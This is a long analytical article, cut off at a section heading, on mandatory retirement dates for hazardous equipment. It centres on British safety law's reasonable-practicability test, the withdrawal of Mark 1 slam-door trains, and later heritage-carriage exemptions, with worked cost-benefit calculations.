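# Mandatory retirement dates for hazardous equipment already in use

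## Reasonable practicability and fixed retirement dates

A fixed retirement date is a date in law after which nobody may use a class of existing equipment unless its owner has upgraded it or the regulator has granted an exemption. An exemption is written permission to keep using the equipment, usually with conditions and an expiry date. Governments, sometimes acting together, have set retirement dates for slam-door railway carriages, single-hull oil tankers, iron gas mains and network devices that their makers no longer update. The European Union has set dates for AI already on the market when its new rules began to apply.

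British safety law normally sets no retirement date for old equipment. It requires the owner to do what is reasonably practicable, and leaves the owner to work out what that means for that equipment.

### The general duty and the Edwards test

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts a general duty on every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 2 applies this duty to, among other things, providing and maintaining plant, which covers machinery and equipment. Section 3 extends it, with the same qualification, to people outside the workforce whom the business may put at risk, such as train passengers. Neither section defines "reasonably practicable".

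The definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

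So the owner bears a heavy burden of proof. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, tells inspectors in its *Drafting notices* that where a duty is qualified by reasonable practicability, the existence of a risk should be enough to uphold an enforcement notice, even if the inspector finds it hard to identify which reasonable step the owner missed. Under the Edwards test, the owner must also show that the cost of a measure grossly exceeds its benefit to justify leaving it out. The test therefore requires some measures that an ordinary investment appraisal would reject.

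Some dispute that a 1949 judgment should carry so much weight. An article in the safety magazine SHP points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act. When the rail safety regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), consulted on its guidance, Lloyd's Register Group argued that "gross" had been a way of coping with poor information about risk, and that better tools had made plain proportionality good enough. ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2008) replied that Parliament chose the words of the 1974 Act in the light of Edwards, that it would have used different words had it wanted a different test, and that the judgment stands until the courts overrule it. This is a good answer on the law but doesn't really address the point about information, although ORR did say that owners should pay particular attention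 to uncertainty when they decide whether a disproportion is gross.

### Putting numbers on gross disproportion

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's view held by the association of British pipeline operators, reduces the test to one line. An owner may decline a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > 1 × disproportion factor

The law doesn't set the factor, which is a number above 1. HSE has no algorithm for it and uses rules of thumb from its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. ORR dropped fixed multipliers from its guidance in 2008 because it thought decisions varied too much, but its *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) still cites the Sizewell figures as a guide. When ORR asked railway companies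 what they did in practice, few had a usual ratio, though Transport for London and ScotRail both used about three to one.

To divide costs by benefits, the owner needs both in pounds. Officials express the benefit of avoiding one statistical death as a sum called the value of preventing a fatality, which ORR gives as £2,467,000 for 2024. The figure largely reflects what people say they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, and is not meant as the price of a particular life. If 100,000 people would each pay £24.67 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2,467,000 to prevent, on average, one death.

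Suppose a fleet of trains has a fault that kills one passenger every twenty years on average. A retrofit, meaning a safety measure fitted to equipment already in service, would cure the fault for £5 million. It would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, a benefit worth 0.05 × £2,467,000, or £123,350. If the fleet has twenty years left to run, the total benefit is £2,467,000 and the cost is about twice that, so with a factor of 3 the owner must do the work. If the fleet has only five years left, the benefit falls to £616,750 and the cost is about eight times that, so the owner may refuse.

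HSE would also expect the owner to discount future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. That lowers the twenty-year benefit to about £2.1 million but doesn't change the result in either case. The choice of factor matters much more. With a factor of 10, the Sizewell figure for high risks to the public, the owner would have to fit the device in both cases.

Most decisions do not involve this calculation. HSE says that probably the majority of its judgements compare what an owner does with relevant good practice. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument or let one undermine an existing standard. The calculation is most useful where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit, as is often the case with old equipment.

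### Why old and new equipment get different answers

HSE acknowledges that an existing plant may comply with the law and still be more dangerous than a similar new one. Retrofitting a feature can be physically awkward and usually costs more than including it in the original design. The installation work also carries risks, which the owner must weigh against the later benefit. The expense also brings fewer years of benefit in an old plant, which is why the answer changed for the invented fleet.

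Existing and new plants also have different baselines. The owner of an existing plant compares each option with the present situation. A new plant has no present situation, so HSE expects its builder to start from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as current good practice, and ask what more could be done. A measure required in every new plant can therefore remain optional in an existing one.

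The test takes into account how people use the equipment, how many of them it exposes to danger and what a shutdown would cost. It does not consider whether the particular company can afford the measure, because HSE wants a level playing field. A measure that is not reasonably practicable across a whole system may still be so where the danger is greatest or the measure is cheapest, and HSE expects owners to check. Nexus, which runs the Tyne and Wear Metro, told ORR that re-engineering its escalators would be grossly disproportionate because most accidents on them were minor, so it paid for a passenger education programme instead. The train operator LNER considered several ways to improve its 65 Azuma trains' sanders, which drop sand on the rails to help wheels grip, and ruled out two as grossly disproportionate. A third was close enough to the threshold that LNER planned further sensitivity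 tests and outside review.

The general duty gives old equipment no standing permission to remain in use. This differs from grandfathering, in which the law lets existing equipment continue under older rules while new equipment meets stricter ones. Owners must review their assessments regularly, and HSE warns that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A retrofit that an owner could properly refuse one year may become compulsory later because the parts have become cheaper, even if the law has not changed.

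The treatment of remaining life is still a weak point. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical fleet expects to scrap it in five years and correctly declines the retrofit. The replacement is delayed, and five years later the owner repeats the calculation and gets the same result. Four such assessments in a row would let the trains run unmodified for twenty years, even though the retrofit would have been compulsory if the owner had assumed a twenty-year life at the outset. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A fixed date prevents it because the owner no longer estimates the fleet's expected life.

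### What a prohibition changes

*The Railway Safety Regulations 1999*, made under the 1974 Act, work differently from the general duty. Regulation 5 forbids anyone to run passenger trains with hinged doors unless the doors have central locking, which lets one member of staff lock and unlock them all together. The regulation does not mention cost. In a consultation on these carriages, ORR (2020) said the relevant regulations "are not qualified by 'reasonably practicable'", so operators must fit the locks.

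The wording supports ORR's view, because the drafters included the qualification where they wanted it elsewhere in the same Regulations. Railways need the more advanced form of train protection, which supervises a train's speed throughout its journey, only where it is reasonably practicable to install it.

An operator accused of breaking regulation 5 therefore cannot defend itself by showing that central locking costs fifty times what it saves. The remaining questions are factual, such as whether the train was carrying fare-paying passengers and whether its doors had the locks. ORR's 2025 review likewise found that companies do not usually need a cost-benefit analysis when deciding on a measure that legislation already requires.

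The government still weighs cost against risk, but it does so once, for the whole class of equipment, before it makes the law. Officials prepared an impact assessment for the 1999 Regulations, for example. They can also consider factors that an individual owner need not. According to HSE's guidance, the commission then responsible for proposing safety regulations took account of societal concerns, including the loss of public trust that follows some kinds of accident. Owners need to consider most such concerns only where regulations or guidance call for it, although HSE expects every owner to give extra weight to large numbers of deaths at one time.

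The remaining flexibility is in the timetable, the scope of the ban and the power to exempt. Prescott signed the Regulations on 30 July 1999, but regulation 5 took effect only on 1 January 2005, which gave operators almost five and a half years' notice. The ban does not cover trains that carry no fare-paying passengers or railways where no line speed exceeds 25 miles an hour. Under regulation 6 the regulator may exempt a person, a train or a class of either, attach conditions and a time limit, and revoke the exemption at any time. It must have regard to "all other circumstances of the case", a phrase broad enough to include cost.

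ORR treats cost as relevant only to how long an operator may take to comply. ORR's *Guide to Operation of Mark 1 type and hinged door rolling stock* (2021) gives two examples of what might justify an exemption: the operator has another engineering solution at least as safe as central locking, or it has a dated programme for fitting the locks and needs more time to finish. When a heritage operator challenged a refusal in court (discussed in a later section), Mrs Justice Thornton (2023), in *R (WCRC) v ORR*, quoted the regulator's view that cost could help to show how long the work should take but was not a sufficient reason never to do it.

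A fixed retirement date also changes the default from continued use to withdrawal, which may matter more in practice than the missing words about cost. Under the general duty, the owner can decide to keep using the equipment without asking first. ORR says that it does not routinely scrutinise such decisions, so a poor one can stand until an inspection or an accident exposes it. Once a prohibition takes effect, an owner who wants to continue has to ask in advance and provide evidence. The equipment stays out of service while the regulator decides, and remains so if it refuses.

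### Four forms of deadline

Deadlines for old equipment come in four main forms, which differ in what settles the date for any one item.

| Form of deadline | What settles the date for one item | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Single calendar date | The calendar alone, whatever the item's age or condition | British slam-door trains; AI already on the EU market |
| Dates staged by age or type | When the item was built, or which design category it belongs to | Single-hull oil tankers |
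| Long programme with annual targets | The owner's choice of what to replace in each year's quota | British iron gas mains |
| Period running from an event | The event itself, such as the end of support, after which a manufacturer issues no more security updates | Unsupported network devices under the 2026 US order |

Real schemes can combine a calendar date with some staging by equipment type. The 1999 Regulations banned Mark 1 rolling stock (carriages with a weak body on a strong underframe) from 1 January 2003, but allowed carriages with a specified safety modification to run until 1 January 2005.

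A single date is the easiest to understand and enforce, but it is also the most likely to send every owner to the same few manufacturers at once. Staged dates spread out the orders and can retire the most dangerous items first, if age or design is a fair guide to danger. An annual target suits equipment that nobody could replace all at once, such as the pipes under a city's streets. However, it leaves the owner to decide which pipes to replace first, and a regulator who counts only the total replaced may miss a bad choice of order. If the deadline is a fixed period after the end of support, the regulator sets the length of the period, but the manufacturer decides when it starts by choosing when to stop issuing updates.

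## The withdrawal of Britain's slam-door commuter trains

Until 2005, many commuters into London from south-east England travelled in Mark 1 carriages, most of which were built in the 1960s and 1970s. The commuter fleet consisted mainly of electric multiple units, which are sets of carriages with their own motors. People called them slam-door trains after their hinged doors, which passengers opened and shut themselves.

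The trains had two unrelated faults. Their bodies were weak in a collision, and passengers could open the doors while the train was moving. The 1999 Regulations dealt with each fault in a separate prohibition.

### Weak bodies and unlocked doors

Mark 1 carriages had a strong steel underframe beneath the floor. HSE's *Train protection systems and Mark I rolling stock*, a guide to the Regulations, describes how one vehicle's underframe could ride up over another's in a collision and break into the space where passengers were sitting. This is called overriding. Mark 1 carriages had no feature to make it less likely, and their weak bodies gave passengers little protection when it happened.

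On 12 December 1988 a moving train hit a stationary one near Clapham Junction in south London, killing 35 people. ORR's *Revising Railway Safety Regulations* (2014) names the design of Mark 1 stock as a factor in the outcome of this collision and two others, at Hither Green and Cannon Street. The design made the collisions' consequences worse but did not cause them.

Serious collisions were rare, however. According to Railway Gazette, HSE estimated in 1998 that keeping the fleet in use would lead to about one death a year that better crashworthiness could have prevented.

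The doors killed more people, usually one at a time. Passengers could open them from the inside at any speed. A writer for RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, remembers people jumping out before the train had stopped and others running after a departing train, opening a door and climbing in. The Health and Safety Executive counted 324 deaths from falls between 1972 and 1990, or about 17 a year.

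Officials and ministers were slow to blame the doors. In Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, a transport minister said there was no evidence that faulty doors had caused any death or major injury between 1985 and 1989. He attributed the accidents to other causes, such as passengers slipping while boarding or leaving stationary trains. Another 19 people died in falls in 1990, and Hansard (1991) records that the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, then asked it for an independent investigation. HSE's preliminary report found that faulty locks might have caused a small proportion of the 324 deaths, and it criticised how British Rail, the state-owned operator, monitored maintenance. Central locking would help prevent falls because it holds the door shut even if a passenger turns the handle or the ordinary catch fails.

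Deaths then fell sharply. The yearly figures in Hansard (2000) average 18 from 1984 to 1991–92, with a peak of 26 in 1987. Deaths dropped to nine in 1992–93 and three in 1995–96, and averaged just under three a year over the five years to 1999–2000.

Central locking was only part of the reason for the fall in train-door deaths. British Rail began fitting it to existing trains in the early 1990s, and by July 1996 every train on its long-distance InterCity services had it (Hansard, 1996). But the largest single drop came early, and British Rail credited it to engineering improvements and warnings to passengers, as Wolmar reported in *BR cuts number of train-door deaths by half*. The company had improved maintenance and staff training, and had fitted fluorescent strips that showed when a door was open. The minister who announced in 1996 that all InterCity trains had central locking also credited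 greater awareness and better maintenance after HSE's investigation. ORR later attributed "further reductions" to the locks. The annual totals do not show how much each measure contributed.

Most of the improvement came before the 1999 Regulations. British Rail achieved it under the general duty, under some pressure from HSE but without a retirement date. By the time the government banned unlocked hinged doors, between two and five people a year were dying in falls.

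### The British Rail study of 1995

British Rail found no comparable improvement for the carriages' weak bodies at a price it thought reasonable. Five people died in a collision at Cowden in 1994, and in May 1995 the inquiry recommended that the railway replace its old Mark 1 stock or refurbish it to more modern standards. British Rail had already studied refurbishment, and someone leaked the study to the Labour Party. *Safety work on BR carriages 'too expensive'* (Wolmar, 1995) reported its main findings on 5 September 1995.

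The author, the British Rail manager Tony Roche, had considered four ways to refurbish the carriages. The cheapest would have cost £31.5 million for each life saved, when the usual benchmark for such spending was between £1 million and £2 million. Even with the top of that range multiplied by 10, the highest disproportion factor in HSE's rules of thumb, British Rail would have had to spend only £20 million per life. British Rail therefore had a strong case under the reasonable practicability test for leaving the carriages as they were.

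Roche also argued that accidents were few and that passengers had accepted the older trains because they expected better ones. The second argument depended on the better trains arriving, but the railway had recently lost an order for several hundred new coaches because the government wanted private finance and the train builders thought the deal unworkable. About 2,500 Mark 1 coaches were in use in 1995, and 1,400 were forecast to remain in 2000. In February 2002 there were still about 1,500. The two counts may not cover exactly the same vehicles, but replacement had clearly slipped, and each year of delay exposed passengers to a risk that the owners had judged too expensive to fix on coaches with a short remaining life.

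After privatisation in the mid-1990s, train operators leased their carriages from other firms, and ORR says the high cost of leasing discouraged them from replacing Mark 1 stock. ORR describes the 1999 Regulations as a way to require safety measures for which there had been "little market incentive".

### Regulations 4 and 5

HSE published draft regulations in May 1998. Frank Davies, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, said that only new regulations could ensure progress within a reasonable time. The draft gave operators until 1 January 2003 to either withdraw their Mark 1 carriages or protect them against overriding and fit central locking.

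By December the plan had changed. Philip Thornton (1998) reported in *End in sight for slam-door rail carriages* that HSE would allow longer for the locks and would order the removal of all Mark 1 stock by 2007. On 20 July 1999 the Deputy Prime Minister, John Prescott, announced that every Mark 1 carriage would be off the network sooner, by the end of 2004 (Hansard, 1999). He signed the Regulations ten days later.

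Regulation 4, which bans Mark 1 stock from 1 January 2003, applies to the company in charge of the track as well as the train operator. A carriage could run until 1 January 2005 if it was fitted with an interlocking device to stop the underframe of one modified vehicle from riding over that of another. Where it was not practicable to prevent overriding completely, the device had to limit it as far as practicable.

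*The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* base the ban on a dangerous structural feature rather than the age of the train. They define Mark 1 stock as any carriage whose body relies mainly on the underframe for its lengthwise strength. As HSE pointed out, this covers some historic vehicles that are older than the Mark 1 series. It excludes an old underframe with a new crash-resistant body, which an owner could run indefinitely.

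Regulation 5, on hinged doors without central locking, took effect on 1 January 2005. Most carriages with such doors were Mark 1 stock, which had to be withdrawn by the same day anyway. The regulation therefore mainly affected newer carriages, including about 350 Mark 2 coaches that had stronger bodies but the same kind of door.

| Date | What the owner had to do by then |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2003 | Withdraw each Mark 1 carriage, give it a new body or fit the interlocking device |
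| 1 January 2005 | Withdraw or rebody every remaining Mark 1 carriage, including those with the device |
| 1 January 2005 | Withdraw any other carriage with hinged doors or fit central locking |

Regulation 4, like regulation 5, exempted trains without fare-paying passengers. It also exempted London Underground and three other urban operators. The Regulations also required train protection, equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red signal.

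Older permissions did not exempt the carriages from these dates. In Hansard (2002), a minister explains that unmodified vehicles had "grandfather" rights under separate rules and needed no new approval to run. The ban on carrying fare-paying passengers still applied to them from January 2003.

The final Regulations dealt with the weak carriage bodies first and gave operators two more years for the slam doors, although the doors were killing more people. At the time of the 1998 draft, falls from slam doors were killing two to four people a year, while HSE estimated that the weak bodies were killing one. One likely reason for the order is that a collision can kill dozens of people at once, as at Clapham. Another is that collision victims have done nothing to cause the accident, while some of those who fell had opened the door themselves.

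### The cup-and-cone device and its cost

HSE had in mind a device called the cup and cone for the 2003 deadline. It interlocked the ends of two Mark 1 trains as they collided, so that neither underframe could climb over the other. HSE tested it by running a train into a stationary carriage at 35 miles an hour, to reproduce the conditions at Clapham. Vic Coleman, the Chief Inspector of Railways, called the device a relatively inexpensive alternative to replacing the trains or giving them new bodies.

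The device protected against only a narrow range of collisions. In Hansard (2002), the minister Lord Falconer passed on HSE's advice that it would give substantial protection when two Mark 1 units collided at up to about 35 miles an hour. It was not designed for a collision between a Mark 1 unit and any other type of train. It also added little protection between the carriages of a single unit, because these were unlikely to override one another anyway. As operators brought in new trains, fewer of the possible collisions would be between two Mark 1 units, so the device would become less useful.

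Lord Falconer also gave the figures needed to work out the device's value. The 1999 regulatory impact assessment for the Regulations had put the cost at between £7,000 and £11,000 per carriage, and about 1,500 carriages were still running in February 2002. HSE had estimated in 1999 that the device would prevent 0.5 equivalent fatalities a year, a measure that counts each injury as a fraction of a death. According to Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, British Rail in the early 1990s counted a serious injury as a tenth of a death and a slight one as a two-hundredth.

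A modified carriage could run for two more years, from January 2003 to January 2005. The sum is therefore:

1,500 × £7,000 = £10.5 million, or 1,500 × £11,000 = £16.5 million

0.5 equivalent fatalities a year × 2 years = 1 equivalent fatality

The device would have cost the railway between £10.5 million and £16.5 million for each equivalent fatality avoided. HSE's benchmark in its assessment of train protection was £2.65 million, according to a July answer in Hansard (2002), so the device would have cost four to six times the benchmark.

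The device's cost-to-benefit ratio of four to six was below HSE's highest factor of 10, but it was calculated using a benchmark of £2.65 million that already included a large allowance. The railway applied that figure only to risks near the limit of what was tolerable. Its ordinary value of preventing a fatality in 1998 was £0.95 million, and at that value the device cost between 11 and 17 times its benefit. By July 2002 HSE had also stopped encouraging railway companies to use a higher value than the one for road safety, which was £1.14 million.

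The cost per carriage and the safety benefit are 1999 estimates, but the carriage count is from 2002 and the benchmark is in 1997–98 prices. HSE's estimate of 0.5 was presumably for the larger 1999 fleet, which Railway Gazette put at 1,950 coaches. The table shows how the answer changes with this and two other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost per equivalent fatality avoided | Multiple of £2.65 million |
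|---|---|---|
| 1,500 carriages, two years of use | £10.5m to £16.5m | 4.0 to 6.2 |
| 1,950 carriages, two years of use | £13.7m to £21.5m | 5.2 to 8.1 |
| 1,500 carriages, four years of use | £5.3m to £8.3m | 2.0 to 3.1 |
| 1,500 carriages, two years of use, half the benefit | £21m to £33m | 7.9 to 12.5 |

The four-year case is roughly HSE's plan of December 1998, with modification by 2003 and removal by 2007. Under that plan, the device's cost per life saved would have been two to three times the benchmark, which an owner might well have had to accept. When ministers brought the removal date forward to the end of 2004, they halved the device's working life and so doubled its cost per life saved, which made the modification deadline much harder to justify.

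All four cases use a constant fleet size after 2003, but the fleet was shrinking, which would have reduced the benefit further. However, carriages fitted before the deadline would have provided some extra months of protection.

The industry noticed the problem at once. In 1999 Railway Gazette wrote that it was "barely conceivable" that anyone could justify the device financially for two years of use. It also said the railway inspectorate had stopped pretending that the rule met the benchmark of about £2 million per life saved, since many of the carriages would run only in the rush hour by 2003.

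### From the first deadline to the last train

The three companies that ran Mark 1 commuter trains, South West Trains, Connex South Eastern and South Central, did not fit the device. In 2002 they applied to HSE for an exemption from the modification. Hansard's *Rail safety* shows that HSE put their application out to public consultation and expected to decide in the autumn.

HSE granted it because, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Rolling stock*, HSE and the industry had agreed to speed up the installation of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which most of the railway used to meet the train protection duty. TPWS makes collisions less likely, whereas the cup and cone could only reduce the harm they caused. HSE had earlier estimated that TPWS would halve the risk of collisions and derailments. If HSE did not allow for this in its figure of 0.5 equivalent fatalities, the true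 benefit of the cup and cone was nearer 0.25 a year, as in the last row of the table.

The railway had to finish installing TPWS by the start of 2004 anyway, so the agreement only brought the protection forward. It still looks like a good decision, because TPWS protected passengers in every type of train, and Evans found that between its installation and early 2012 Britain had no fatal accident of the kind that automatic train protection prevents. The public cost of the abandoned device was small. HSE spent about £1.5 million between 1996 and 1999 on research into the crashworthiness of Mark 1 stock, including the cup and cone, and Hansard records that operators received no public money for fitting it.

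The exemption removed the need to modify the carriages, but they still had to be replaced by the end of 2004. In 1999 Railway Gazette had warned that this would be difficult. Two operators would have to replace some 1,300 coaches earlier than planned, and their franchises were due to end at about the same time as the first deadline. They therefore had little reason to commit to new trains that a successor might run. There was no agreement on how to handle this, and the magazine thought the new trains would be late unless someone ordered them immediately.

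The replacement was then delayed further because Railtrack, which owned the track, had failed to provide enough power for the network in south London. The transport minister John Spellar said in April 2003 that 300 to 350 vehicles might therefore have to run beyond December 2004 (Hansard, 2003). The Strategic Rail Authority, the public body in charge of the replacement programme, hoped to remove them in the spring of 2005.

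According to ORR's *Mark 1 rolling stock*, the slam-door commuter fleet had left the network by the end of November 2005, eleven months after the deadline. A few carriages continued to run under exemptions, most of them on heritage and charter trains (covered in the next section). While the commuter trains remained in use, the railway reduced the danger by installing TPWS and fitting bars across the doors' pull-down windows.

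The date seems to have sped up withdrawal, although it was not met. Between September 1995 and February 2002 the number of Mark 1 carriages fell by about 1,000, or roughly 160 a year. The remaining 1,500 left service in under four years, at nearly 400 a year. Some would have gone in that period without a ban because they were reaching the end of their lives. But operators had not planned to replace so many so soon, and ORR credits the Regulations with changing what franchise agreements required of rolling stock.

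The government had set a single legal deadline for withdrawing the carriages without making sure that the power supply would be ready for their replacements. A train operator could not strengthen Railtrack's power supply, and if it had parked 300 carriages on 1 January 2005 with nothing to replace them, commuters would have had fewer trains.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Critics of the Regulations argued that the same money could have saved more lives, and the figures for the cup and cone support them. If £1.14 million was the most officials would ordinarily pay to prevent a road death, the £10.5 million to £16.5 million for the device could have prevented nine to fourteen road deaths, provided enough worthwhile road schemes were waiting for funds.

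Evans describes research for the British government which found that people, on average, placed much the same value on preventing a death on the railway as on the road, even after the Ladbroke Grove train collision killed 31 people in October 1999. Collisions and derailments accounted for only about 8% of accidental deaths on British railways from 2000 to 2009, excluding trespassers, while level crossings accounted for 39%. These figures do not prove that level crossings were the better investment, since Evans found few published cost-benefit studies of them.

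HSE did not defend the withdrawal on cost grounds. When critics raised the cost in 1998, its chief executive, Jenny Bacon, replied that "we are not working to any figure per life saved". Davies said that the public expected and deserved safer trains. Evans attributes such replies to a traditional belief in the railway industry that any preventable accident should be prevented. He understands why people hold this belief, particularly when the victims are blameless and the press will later ask who decided against the safety measure. But the principle takes no account of how small the risk is or how much the measure costs. In his view, Parliament avoided the question of reasonable practicability by passing specific regulations, and thereby valued the lives at stake more highly than usual.

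ORR's point about incentives is a better reply. Money that a leasing company did not spend on carriages would not have gone to road safety, so the realistic alternative to the ban was probably more years of Mark 1 trains. This argument holds only to the extent that private firms bore the cost. Evans thinks that taxpayers probably paid for most of TPWS through railway subsidies. If they also paid for the early replacement of the trains, the government had a choice about where to spend the money.

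The critics' case is convincing for the cup and cone, where HSE's exemption had much the same effect as accepting it, but less convincing for the withdrawal itself. Most of the carriages were between 25 and 45 years old by the final deadline, and their owners would have had to replace them before long. The ban's cost was therefore that of buying new trains a few years early. The new trains had bodies that were stronger in any collision, doors that passengers could not open on the move, and room for train protection equipment from the start. Commuters also got newer trains, a benefit not counted in the cost per life saved.

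## Exemptions for heritage carriages after the deadline

The ban on hinged doors without central locking took effect on 1 January 2005, but heritage and charter operators ran carriages with these doors on the main line under exemptions for another eighteen years. Regulation 6 lets the regulator grant exemptions after consulting anyone it thinks appropriate. ORR (2020) explained in its consultation on these carriages that the heritage fleets could not have complied at once. The exemptions gave their owners time to fit central locking or something equally effective.

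The largest heritage operator is the West Coast Railway Company, which trades as West Coast Railways. Its best-known train is the Jacobite, a steam service between Fort William and Mallaig in the Scottish Highlands. Many people know it as the Hogwarts Express from the Harry Potter films.

### The ten-year exemption and the proposal to repeal regulation 5

On 7 December 2012 ORR exempted West Coast's carriages until 31 March 2023. ORR's *Certificate of Exemption*, as updated in 2018, lists more than 120 of them, the oldest built in 1890. In place of central locking, West Coast had to use secondary locks, which on most heritage trains are bolts fitted high on the inside of the door. Only a steward could work these locks, except in an emergency. Trained stewards had to watch the doors whenever passengers were on board, and each could look after at most the doors of one carriage or the neighbouring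 doors of two adjoining carriages.

In July 2014 ORR proposed to abolish regulation 5 as part of a government campaign to cut red tape. The slam-door commuter trains had gone, and ORR thought they were unlikely to return, partly because hinged doors could hardly meet newer rules on access for disabled people. About 350 heritage vehicles were still available for main-line use under exemptions. ORR believed charter operators' staff could manage the risk at the doors. Under its proposal, a Mark 1 carriage with secondary locks and certain crash protection would no longer have needed an individual exemption.

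The proposal would have turned a temporary permission into something close to grandfathering, with bolts as the permanent standard. Regulation 5 remained in force, but the proposal is awkward for ORR's later position because in 2014 ORR thought bolts and stewards were good enough for heritage trains.

### Two deaths and a second deadline

In August 2016 a Gatwick Express passenger put their head out of a droplight, the pull-down window in a train door, and died after hitting a signal gantry. In December 2018 a Great Western passenger died in a similar way after hitting a tree branch. Thornton records that the two deaths led ORR to reconsider the risk from the remaining hinged-door carriages.

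The deaths had little to do with door locks. Neither passenger fell from a train, and ORR's barrister accepted in court that regulation 5 does not cover windows. The Great Western train was a High Speed Train, a type used on InterCity services, so it very probably had central locking already. ORR argued that central locking gives people less need to lean out. To open most of West Coast's doors, people have to lower the window and reach out to turn the handle.

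By 2020 ORR had a better reason to return to the subject, because the railway was scrapping newer hinged-door carriages with central locking and heritage operators could buy the second-hand parts at reasonable cost. ORR also thought that operators could now fit the equipment without spoiling an old carriage, which had not been possible in the late 1990s. It described the bolts as an "interim arrangement" and considered 21 years long enough to rely on them.

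On 9 May 2019 ORR told every heritage operator by letter that it would issue no more exemptions from regulation 5 after 31 March 2023, which gave them almost four years' notice. But its July 2021 guidance still allowed exemptions in exceptional circumstances. ORR had in effect set a second retirement date without new legislation, by announcing how it would use its power to exempt.

It did not do the same for the carriages' weak bodies. ORR still exempts Mark 1 stock from regulation 4 if the carriages have crash pillars and couplings that resist overriding, and if the owner can show that it has maintained them. In April 2026 ORR's public register, *Mark 1 and hinged door rolling stock exemptions*, listed nine operators with such exemptions, most of which were valid until March 2028. ORR probably treats the two differently because a Mark 1 carriage would need a new body to fall outside regulation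 4 and would then hardly be a heritage carriage, whereas central locking leaves it looking much the same.

### Bolts worked by stewards and central locking

With central locking, lights on the outside of the carriages show the guard whether the doors are locked. Carriages with bolts have no such lights. Stewards bolt the doors by hand along the length of the train, and the guard has to assume that every steward has done so.

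On 2 October 2020 a West Coast train left York with a door open. ORR said central locking would have prevented this because the system could not have completed its locking sequence with a door open, so the guard would have had to find and close the door before the train could leave.

In June 2022 a passenger got off another West Coast train as it was pulling out of Reading, and platform staff caught him. In one account, the passenger overcame the steward and opened the door himself. But according to ORR's letter to the company, the steward was put in a difficult position and, contrary to training, released the bolt and opened the door. Central locking would have helped in either case, because only the guard could have released the door.

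West Coast argued that its arrangements were as safe as central locking. Trained stewards worked the doors, and the trains were pre-booked excursions whose passengers differed from commuters. It said central locking also relies on staff and could trap people after a crash or fire. ORR had exempted the company for ten years and given it a safety certificate, but had never compared the two systems.

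ORR replied that the comparison was West Coast's job, and it had a low opinion of the company's attempt. West Coast had scored each hazard on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and severity, then lowered the severity score to allow for its precautions. ORR pointed out that such precautions make a fall less likely but no less severe. The company had also counted the British Transport Police as a precaution, although it could not guarantee that any officers would be there.

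ORR has the stronger argument. A steward may have four sets of doors to watch and can be distracted or intimidated. British safety regulations rank instructions to staff as the weakest kind of precaution, and that kind of precaution failed in the incidents at York and Reading. But nobody was hurt in either, and two near misses are too few to estimate how often a passenger would die.

### The 2021 cost assessment

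In July 2021 ORR published an assessment of the cost of central locking, based on figures from three heritage operators that had fitted it or were fitting it. The highest cost was £26,250 a carriage. ORR understood that no heritage operator ran more than four trains a day, and estimated that equipping four twelve-carriage trains would cost £1,393,920. It described this as well below the £2,017,000 that officials then used as the value of preventing a fatality.

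The figures do not quite agree. Forty-eight carriages at £26,250 each would cost £1,260,000, but ORR's total works out at £29,040 a carriage. The discrepancy carried over into the court case. The judge said that an operator could equip 21 carriages beyond the first 48, or 69 in all, before the cost reached the value of one fatality, but she also gave the limit as 77. The limit is 69 at £29,040 a carriage and 77 at £26,250.

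More seriously, ORR compared the cost with the benefit of preventing one death without asking whether the locks would prevent one. In March 2023 it conceded that it had made "no attempt" to analyse the risk of a death on West Coast's trains. It said it had only meant to give operators cost information to weigh against the risk on their own services.

Under the ordinary test of reasonable practicability, the number of deaths that the locks must prevent to be worth fitting is:

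cost ÷ (disproportion factor × value of preventing a fatality)

With a factor of 1, which gives safety no extra weight, this comes to £1,393,920 ÷ £2,017,000, or 0.69 deaths over the life of the locks. If the carriages have twenty years of service left, that is one death every 29 years.

The table repeats the calculation with HSE's rule-of-thumb factors of 2 and 10 for risks to the public, and with two higher costs. In September 2021 West Coast said it would have to equip over 130 carriages at about £30,000 each, which comes to £3.9 million, although the company wrote "at least £3 million". By November 2022 its estimate was £7 million, including lost revenue.

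| Cost | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,393,920 (ORR, four trains) | One death every 29 years | Every 58 years | Every 289 years |
| £3.9 million (130 carriages) | One death every 10 years | Every 21 years | Every 103 years |
| £7 million (West Coast, 2022) | One death every 6 years | Every 12 years | Every 58 years |

Each entry is the lowest death rate at which an operator would have to fit the locks. The calculation assumes that the locks would prevent every such death and leaves out discounting.

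The true rate is unknown, but the two serious incidents at York and Reading in the three years from 2020 to 2022 allow a rough guess. If one such incident in twenty killed somebody, which is purely an assumption, there would be a death every thirty years. With a factor of 2, that rate would justify equipping four trains but not the whole fleet. With a factor of 10, it would justify both. The pandemic kept many trains out of service in those years, so the normal rate of incidents may be higher.

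So under the general duty, West Coast would have had an arguable case for refusing to fit the locks to its whole fleet. ORR's comparison made the locks look like clearly good value, which they may not have been. But the duty in Regulation 5 does not depend on cost, so ORR could insist on the locks without showing that they were good value.

### The High Court judgment

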